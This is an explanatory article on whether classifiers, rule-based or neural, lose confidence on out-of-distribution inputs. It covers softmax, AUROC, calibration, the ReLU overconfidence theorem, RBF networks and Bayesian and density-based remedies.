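# Do rule-based classifiers become less confident outside their training data, as neural networks often do not?

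## What does it mean for a classifier to be confident about an unfamiliar input?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into ten kinds of object. A training algorithm usually derives the decision procedure from labelled examples. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which is the probability, or a score that people read as one, given to the predicted class. Users want confidence to fall when an input resembles nothing in the training examples, because the classifier then has little evidence for its answer.

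Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* that the Tsetlin machine, a classifier built from logical rules, becomes less confident outside its training data on a small artificial data set, while a small neural network stays confident. If that held generally, it would be a good reason to prefer rules wherever strange inputs are likely. But "unfamiliar" and "less confident" each have several meanings in this literature, and a model can do well under one meaning and badly under another.

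### Scores, probabilities and rules

A neural network passes an input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, and ends with one score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the confidence is the largest of these, 0.67. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high confidences to the fast-growing exponential in softmax. With two classes, a single score $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it into a probability. A score of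 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.95, and −3 gives 0.05, which means a confidence of 0.95 in the other class.

The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". With $K$ classes, the confidence, meaning the highest of these probabilities, therefore cannot drop below $1/K$.

A rule-based classifier classifies an input by applying if-then conditions to its features. A single rule for loan applications might be "if the applicant has missed two payments, refuse". A rule list is an ordered set of rules in which the first match determines the answer, such as "if two missed payments, refuse; otherwise, if income is at least 40,000, approve; otherwise, refuse". A decision tree checks one condition at a time, and each result determines which condition it checks next. For example, it might first check whether income is at least 40,000, then check missed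 payments if it is or savings if it isn't. Each path through the tree is a rule. An ensemble combines many models, for example by taking a vote among 100 trees.

Rule-based classifiers can produce probabilities too. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle et al., 2025) describes a list that checks features one at a time and stops once its confidence is high enough for a decision. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, commonly uses the share of trees that vote for the winning class as its confidence, so 80 votes out of 100 give 0.8. *MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) describes such scores as heuristics because they put predictions in a sensible order of likelihood but don't guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

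### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, and its support is the region where such examples can occur. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this process would produce rarely or never. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) instead applies the term to whole data sets, when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and testing. By that definition, data from a hospital whose patients are somewhat older than those in the training data is OOD, even if nearly every individual patient looks ordinary. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors reserve the term for examples of new classes, while others include changes of style or context.

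The experiments on confidence mix at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input has a feature value outside the range in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives two examples: rain heavier than the designers anticipated, and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If software that expects Celsius receives a reading of 68 °F, it treats a mild day as 68 °C, which is hotter than any weather on Earth. Comparing each feature with its minimum and maximum in the training data detects such inputs.

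That check misses unseen combinations of ordinary values. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, imagine a loan applicant who is an immigrant, relatively young and very well educated. Each trait is common enough, but nobody in the training set has all three. They detect such cases by checking whether an input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull is shaped like a rubber band stretched around pins. About half of the test samples in a standard data set on adult incomes fell outside the hull to some extent, as did about 15% of more than a million patient records from the US Veterans Affairs health system.

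Those figures also show why the hull cannot define OOD. The patient records outside it came from the same collection as those inside, in a cross-validation that held out one part at a time. A typical new record can fall just outside the hull by chance. The hull can also include regions with no training data, such as the empty middle of a ring of training points.

An unfamiliar input can also belong to a class that was not in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Every pixel's brightness is within the permitted range, so a range check does not flag the picture, yet neither label is correct. Training does not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes airplanes from cats and dogs. If the airplane happens to share a feature that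 separates cats from dogs, the classifier can still be highly confident in its label.

A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, and the classifier may well find it. High confidence on such inputs is not a fault if the answers are right. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that correctly classifies noisy images, or scans from another hospital, than one that only flags them as different.

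A test set labeled "out-of-distribution" (OOD) may consist mostly of queries within the training range. *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark in which models predict numbers instead of classes, forms its OOD test from the cases with the largest outputs. In its main set of problems, 82.3% of those OOD queries had every input within the training range. Such a test provides little evidence about inputs beyond that range.

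### Three readings of "less confident"

The weakest reading of "less confident" is that a classifier's confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The usual measure is mean maximal confidence, which is the highest class probability for each input, averaged over the set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its mean maximal confidence was 0.949 on new photographs from the same collection and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers.

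The network's confidence fell from about 95% on the familiar photographs to about 80% on the house numbers, so by that measure it became less confident. But its overconfidence, meaning confidence higher than the rate of correct predictions or high confidence where no class is right, grew about twentyfold. On the photographs, the network was right 91% of the time, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. On the house numbers, the excess was 80 points, because the ten classes were animals and vehicles and no prediction could be right. With no evidence for any class, an even split would have given each one 10%.

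When unfamiliar inputs do have right answers, a classifier can also become less confident and still be overconfident. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 daytime photographs right with an average confidence of 0.95, then 50 of 100 night photographs right with an average confidence of 0.80. Its average confidence has dropped by 15 percentage points, while its accuracy has dropped by 45.

A stricter reading asks for the confidence of an uninformed guess. For two classes that usually means 0.5, and Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, show where the number comes from. Suppose that $N$ training examples bear on an input and $s$ of them belong to class 1. Before any data arrive, credit each class with $\alpha$ imaginary examples. The estimated probability of class 1 is then

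$$\frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

With no data, this estimate is one half. After a single example of class 1, it is two thirds if $\alpha = 1$, but approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, which would mean complete certainty from one observation. The imaginary examples bias every estimate towards 0.5, but the bias fades as real examples accumulate, so it is largest when data are scarce and caution is most useful.

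An even split is not always the right target. If a bank approved 90% of past applicants, a model with no useful information about a new applicant could reasonably use that rate and predict "approve" with a confidence of 0.9. That 0.9 would be no more informed by the applicant's details than a confidence of 0.5 would be if the classes were balanced.

On the third, practical reading, confidence on unfamiliar inputs should be low enough that a threshold separates them from familiar ones. The standard measure of this separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible threshold, this curve shows what share of the positive examples score above it and what share of the negative examples do too. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With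 confidence as the score and familiar inputs as the positives, this is the probability that a familiar input gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and two unfamiliar inputs have 0.93 and 0.60, the familiar input has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs tend to get higher confidence.

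AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing all five confidences into the interval between 0.90 and 1.00 without reordering them would leave it unchanged. Detection can therefore succeed even when the stated probabilities are badly wrong. A network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on handwritten digits gave images of uniform random noise an average confidence of 83%, yet the AUROC was 0.99 because real digits almost always scored higher. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.85 on house numbers, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

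The uninformed guess can also fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. Grefsrud and colleagues built one data set in which both classes had identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. A score of 0.5 for a distant point is accurate there, but it doesn't indicate how far the point is from the training data.

### Noise, lack of knowledge and calibration

That last case turns on an old distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data: a fair coin stays unpredictable after a million tosses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, as with a coin nobody has tossed yet. A common way to separate them starts from a collection of plausible models with parameters $\Theta$ and measures uncertainty by entropy, $\mathcal{H}$, which is largest for an even split and zero for certainty:

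$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one is certain of class A and the other is certain of class B, the average is also 0.5, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A user who sees only the average confidence cannot tell which case applies.

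Low confidence is therefore weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues studied photographs from the ImageNet collection that show several objects, where more than one label is defensible. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet were rightly uncertain about these photographs, and confidence-based scores barely separated them from images of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

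The two terms are also less settled than the equation suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use each term for several distinct quantities. *Position* (2025) notes that when only two plausible models remain and they disagree completely, a rival definition based on the number of plausible models puts epistemic uncertainty near zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some cases no amount of further data from the same source helps, while one observation obtained in another way resolves all the epistemic uncertainty. Many textbooks' description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes therefore does not always hold. This can easily happen with OOD inputs, as when a camera system may learn nothing about the night from another million daytime photographs.

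Calibration has the same limit. A classifier is well calibrated on a distribution of inputs if its confidence matches its accuracy there, so that predictions made with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. To check this, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The test inputs normally come from the training distribution, so two classifiers that agree on every input from that distribution would have the same measured calibration even if they disagreed everywhere else.

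Adding a few unfamiliar inputs to the test does little to reveal overconfidence on them. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 990 familiar inputs, but assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 10 unfamiliar ones and gets them all wrong, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rises by at most 0.01. Grefsrud and colleagues warn that familiar points dominate such global measures.

Calibration methods do not solve this problem, because they typically apply the same correction to a given score whatever the input. For example, they might change every 0.80 to 0.70. Green and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy, corrected its confidence with four standard methods, and then tested it on 10,000 images of pure noise. An even split over the ten digits would have given a confidence of 0.10, but most of the corrected confidences were above 0.5,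 and about 30% were above 0.8.

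## Why can a neural network grow more confident far from its data?

In ReLU networks, a very common family of neural networks, high confidence far from the data follows from the arithmetic that produces the scores. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying all the features of almost any input by the same larger and larger number makes the network's confidence in some class approach 1.

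### Straight lines that go on forever

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its own input unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every layer computes only weighted sums plus constants, so each class score is also a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, which is called an affine function. A network with $N$ such units has at most $2^N$ on-off combinations, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the scores are affine on each. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling do not change this, so the theorem also covers many image classifiers.

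A network with one feature $x$ and one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. Let the score of class A be $0.5 \max(0, x)$ and the score of class B always be 1. For positive $x$, A's score minus B's is $0.5x - 1$, and the sigmoid function converts this gap into the probability of A. At $x = 2$ the gap is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. At $x = 4$ the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At $x = 20$ the gap is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 5, none would bear directly on an input of 20, and the extra confidence there would come entirely from extending A's linear score beyond the data.

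Sometimes a model should grow more confident outside its training data. A model that separates fever from normal temperature, trained on readings between 36 and 40 °C, should be more confident of fever at 42 °C than at 38 °C. But it would be even more confident of fever if given 98.6, a healthy reading in Fahrenheit. The theorem describes how confidence grows but does not establish whether the predicted class is right.

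### The proof

The general proof begins with a ray from the origin, the path an input follows as all its features grow in proportion. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

Let $x$ be the starting input and $t$ the factor that scales it. In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + b_k$, where $v_k$ contains the weights for that class and $b_k$ is its constant. Let $k$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over another class $r$ is

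$$g_r(t) = t\,(v_k - v_r) \cdot x + (b_k - b_r)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $t$ while the second stays fixed, so for large $t$ class $k$ is ahead of every other class and its lead keeps growing. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the term for class $k$ gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-g_r(t)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

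The words "almost any input" exclude ties, where two classes share the largest value of $v \cdot x$ and the lead of one over the other never grows. With two classes, ties occur on rays parallel to the decision boundary. An input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing a tie.

The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weight vectors $v_k$ in any region. The small network above violates this condition to the left of zero, where the hidden unit is off. Neither score depends on $x$ there, so the confidence in class B stays at 0.73 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant anyway. Enforcing a violation during training would be one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but they point out that nobody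 knows how to do this.

Scaling every feature at once is a rather specific way to leave the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà proved a version of the result in which only one feature grows, as when a patient record contains a single extreme value. For their result to hold, none of the weights in the final region can be zero, and the classes must have different weights for the growing feature.

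They also examined ensembles of separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated runs of one network with some units randomly switched off. For both, under a similar condition on the weights, the usual uncertainty measures settle at a fixed level as the feature grows, and that level need not be low. If ten networks all become certain far from the data and seven choose class A, the average confidence in A settles at 0.7, much like a vote among trees. If all ten choose A, it settles at 1.

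### Why a temperature does not help

A common way to soften a network's probabilities is to divide all its scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Practitioners usually choose $T$ to calibrate the network on held-out familiar data. With $T = 10$, the small network's confidence at a distance of 20 falls from 0.9999 to 0.71. But the gap, now $(0.5a - 1)/10$, still grows without limit as the distance $a$ increases, and confidence reaches 0.9999 again at $a = 182$.

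The temperature also lowers the confidence at $a = 4$, from 0.73 to 0.52. With two classes, it never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the input at 20 still ranks above the one at 4. A classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold therefore can't reject the distant input while accepting the nearer one.

### A network that does return to an even split

Hein and colleagues contrast this with the radial basis function (RBF) network, an older design built from bumps instead of straight lines. Each training point $x_l$ is the centre of a bump, and the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of them:

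$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every training point, all the bumps are nearly zero, so the scores are too, and softmax converts these nearly equal scores into nearly equal probabilities.

The theorem also specifies how far is far enough. Let $W$ measure how differently the classes weight the bumps: for each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and take the largest total. With $K$ classes, every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $d$ to the nearest training point satisfies

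$$d^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{W}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

For two classes with $\gamma = 1$ and $W = 10$, the confidence is at most 0.51 beyond a distance of about 2.5. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases that distance only to 3.3, because a bump decays quickly.

A ReLU unit responds across an entire half of the space, and more strongly the further an input lies from the edge of that half, whereas a bump responds only near its centre. An RBF network with thousands of bumps is no easier to interpret than a ReLU network, so readability does not explain the difference. The even split depends on the exact formula. If each score also had its own constant, the probabilities far from the data would approach the values set by those constants, which could be 90% for one class.

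### What the experiments found

Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.825 on noise, compared with 0.800 on house numbers and 0.949 on familiar photographs. Half of the noise images were training photographs with their pixels shuffled, and half were random values. All were then blurred and had their contrast stretched.

To find the worst case, they also started from noise images and changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the network's confidence. The resulting "adversarial noise" looked nothing like animals or vehicles, yet the network's average confidence on it was 1.000. The AUROC was 0.035, which means the network was almost always more confident on the noise than on real photographs.

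To test the theorem, they looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the brightness of random noise images for a network to reach 99.9% confidence. They always found one, and over 10,000 trials the median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and 28.1 for house numbers.

However, an image multiplied by 8.1 is generally no longer an image, because pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. All possible images lie in a bounded box, while the theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply to images directly. It also can't explain the 0.800 on house numbers, where every pixel was within range. That figure depends on what the network happened to learn inside the box, where confidence often does fall somewhat on unfamiliar images.

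Scaling up noise can still produce overconfident predictions when pixel values are kept within the permitted range. When Hein and colleagues projected the scaled noise back into that range, the CIFAR-10 network gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, every brightness above about 0.12 ends up at the maximum, so these valid but very odd images are mostly saturated, with scattered darker points.

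The theorem matters more directly for features with no natural upper limit, such as incomes, sensor readings or time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to predictions of a patient's future disease stage, with the time of the prediction as an input. On synthetic and real data, the predictions had reached their limiting distribution at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed visits.

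Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on two artificial data sets with two unbounded features. Nearly all the training points lay within a few tens of units of the origin, while the distant test points lay either 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units from it. For these distant points, ReLU ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave probabilities close to 1, usually with almost no reported uncertainty. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output evidence for each class, gave similar results, except for noisy estimates around 0.9 on one data set. A Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training points, stayed near 0.5.

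Changing the networks' size and training settings sometimes made their probabilities less extreme, but only in networks that had learned the task badly. The Gaussian process, however, was too cautious in the sparse outer part of one data set. Its probabilities there were too close to 0.5, while the neural networks' probabilities nearly matched the true ones. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from such simple data, but their results are what we would expect from the theorem.

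### Training on noise

The most direct remedy is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues tried two versions. In the simpler one, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, for which the training objective rewarded an even split over the classes. In the more demanding one, they first altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible within a small range, then trained on the altered image. The average confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks were:

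| Test images | Standard training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither version made the network less accurate on its own task. Its confidence fell to an even split between classes on the noise and dropped sharply on house numbers, but barely changed on ordinary photographs of other things. So the training made the network less confident on noise and a few things that resemble it in some respect, but had little effect on unfamiliar objects in general.

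This training also does not guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still holds. After training on worst-case noise, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but remained at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For handwritten digits it rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, which no real input would reach.

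### Adding a model of the inputs

A guarantee requires some part of the classifier to keep track of where the data are. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, left the ReLU network in place and added two density models, which estimate how likely a given input is. One describes familiar inputs, with density $p_{\text{in}}$, and the other describes a broad background of unrelated inputs, with density $p_{\text{out}}$. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability of class $y$ among $M$ classes is

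$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\, \frac{1}{M}}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This is a weighted average of the network's answer and an even split. Suppose there are two classes, the network's confidence is 0.99, and the input is nine times as likely under the background model as under the familiar one. The result is $0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.5$, or about 0.55. The averaging can lower the confidence but never changes the predicted class.

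Both density models are sums of bell-shaped bumps, and the proof requires every bump in the background model to be wider than every bump in the model of familiar data. Far from the data, the background density then shrinks more slowly and dominates the average, so the confidence tends to $1/M$ whatever the network outputs. Meinke and Hein also derived an upper limit on the confidence within a ball around a given input. For some noise images, they could certify that the confidence never exceeds $1.1/M$ in the ball, while competing methods became highly confident inside the same balls.

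Meinke and Hein avoided more powerful density models because these can assign high likelihood to strange inputs and offer no direct control far from the data. Their method needs examples of the background, and they used a collection of 80 million small images. Its guarantee depends on distance from the data, but a photograph of an unknown animal may well lie close to the familiar photographs, where the network's own answer has the most weight in the average.

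A related approach estimates density inside the network, after its layers have transformed the input. The *Natural Posterior Network* (NatPN) treats that density as an amount of evidence, and its predictions return to a prior guess as the evidence approaches zero. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which uses NatPN to predict how single cells respond to interventions, restates the theorem that the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray if the weights in the ray's final region have independent rows and the density is smooth enough. The proof reuses the result that a ray ends in a single region. The transformed input again moves off to infinity, but here this lowers the density instead of raising a score.

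### Treating the weights as uncertain

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian approach averages predictions over a distribution of plausible weights. The Laplace approximation estimates this distribution with little computation. It uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and narrower in directions that the data constrain more tightly. This can be done for a finished network without retraining.

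Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what this does to a two-class network. If the score gap at an input has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the confidence is approximately the sigmoid of

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}$$

Far from the data, the mean grows in proportion to distance and the variance in proportion to distance squared. After the square root is taken, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so the confidence settles below 1. If the standard deviation of the gap in the small example is half the distance, the confidence at a distance of 20 is 0.81 instead of 0.9999, and it never exceeds 0.83. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to produce such a limit.

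But the limit can be very close to 1. In the example, it is 0.9999999 if the standard deviation is a twentieth of the distance. A wider distribution lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) removes the remaining overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of distance. This faster growth in variance shrinks the fraction towards zero, and the confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, given the approximations used in the proof.

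The extension's practical benefit varied a great deal. One test measured the share of unfamiliar images, averaged over five collections, that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The extension cut that share from 24.8% to 3.9% for handwritten digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure fell to 24.2% only when the method was tuned with noise images. Correct behaviour infinitely far from the data therefore does little to help a network handle photographs of unfamiliar objects.

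The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists the last-layer Laplace approximation as a tractable addition to any trained network, with two limitations. A single Gaussian cannot represent several separate sets of plausible weights, and a distribution over only the last layer's weights ignores uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute. If those layers map an airplane to the same internal values as a cat, the last layer gives both the same prediction with the same confidence.

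### Newer architectures

Many recent networks use smooth alternatives to ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. One of the most popular, GELU, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side. When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded between −1 and 1, uncertainty far from the data sometimes rose as it should, but not consistently across data sets or amounts of training data.

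Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten does not change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded everywhere. Without it, the output grows without limit for some training sets. Small networks of ordinary width behaved the same way in their experiments.

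Those results are about predicting numbers. For a classifier, a bounded score gap only prevents confidence from reaching 1, and a gap that levels off at 5 still gives a confidence of 0.993. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation, because in some problems a continuing trend is the right prediction.

Rocha and colleagues argue a stronger version of that point against methods that equate distance from the training data with uncertainty. In one test on an artificial wave pattern, a model that had recovered the exact rule behind the data could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those queries, while distance-based methods gave them the highest uncertainty. Low confidence far from the data is the sensible default for a model that has only fitted examples, but too cautious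 for one that has found the rule.

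## When do neural networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs?

Neural networks usually become less confident, though often by too little, on unfamiliar inputs whose features stay within their usual range, such as photographs of strange objects. Most unfamiliar inputs are of this kind, whereas the ReLU theorem concerns inputs whose features grow without limit.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images and text, then checked whether softmax confidence alone could separate familiar test examples from unfamiliar ones. Some of their results were:

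| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.65 | 0.75 |
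| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Tweets | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Every AUROC is above 0.5, so confidence tended to be lower on the unfamiliar inputs in all seven tests. The film-review classifier's confidence of 0.62 was not far above the 0.5 that an even split between its two classes would give. But a confidence of 0.56 with 100 classes is far above an even split, which would give 0.01. The tagger may well have been right about most of the words in weblogs, because blogs are written much like newspapers, so its high confidence on them is less worrying than it looks.

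### What the predictions fall back to

A fall in confidence does not show where the probabilities end up. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose an answer for networks with many input features. As inputs become less like the training data, they argue, predictions tend towards the best constant prediction, which is the single answer a network would give if it had to ignore its input. For training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that penalises wrong predictions, it is

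$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With the usual loss for classifiers, the fallback prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. Ten equally common classes would get 10% each. If one class made up most of the training data, the fallback would be a confident prediction.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight data sets, using two families of convolutional image networks, ResNet and VGG, and a small language model, DistilBERT. They trained the image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested them on corrupted versions, sketches, artistic renditions, clip art, or new subtypes of the same classes. DistilBERT classified Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training set. In two other tasks, networks predicted a number, such as a person's age from a photograph, where the unfamiliar inputs were blurred faces. All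 of these inputs still had correct answers, so the tests provide little evidence about objects from entirely new classes.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gave to the right origin for the test examples. A score of 0.5 means that it could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it always could. They measured the distance between the network's predictions and the class frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

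$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x_i) \log \frac{p_k(x_i)}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k(x_i)$ is the network's probability for class $k$ on test input $x_i$, $q_k$ is the frequency of that class in training, and $N$ is now the number of test inputs. With ten equally common classes, complete certainty gives a distance of 2.30. A confidence of 0.5, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, gives 0.51, and an even split across all ten gives 0.

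The distance between the networks' predictions and the best constant prediction shrank as the OOD score rose, for both images and text and for three different losses. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a variance, and the predicted variance grew as inputs moved further from the training data. This fits a return to the best constant prediction. A general shrinking of outputs towards zero would also produce an even split between classes, but it does not fit the growing variance.

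I put less weight on the Amazon result than on the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified.

Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection favours the hypothesis. Another weakness is that the OOD score can be high for data the network should handle well. For example, a test set of only the white cats from the training data would score high because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set.

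### Why the features shrink

The explanation that Kang and colleagues give involves the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. It runs as follows:

1. Training leaves the weights responsive mainly to a few directions in the space of features, the ones that the training examples use.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values.
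3. The next layer receives these smaller values, which also match its weights poorly, and the signal shrinks again.
4. Near the output little of the input's signal remains, and the biases largely determine the prediction.
5. The biases on their own produce something close to the class frequencies.

The loss compounds across layers. If each of five layers passed on 60% as much signal from an unfamiliar input as from a familiar one, the last layer would output only about 8% as much.

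They checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the weighted features in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions the weights amplify most. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the best constant prediction. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in networks with and without normalisation layers.

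Step 5 is the least obvious, and the theory supports it only if the training examples nearest the decision boundary contain the classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed. In a simplified two-class network with labels of +1 and −1 and a single bias at the end, training makes the bias proportional to the sum of those examples' labels. When the proportions match, the bias approximates the best constant prediction.

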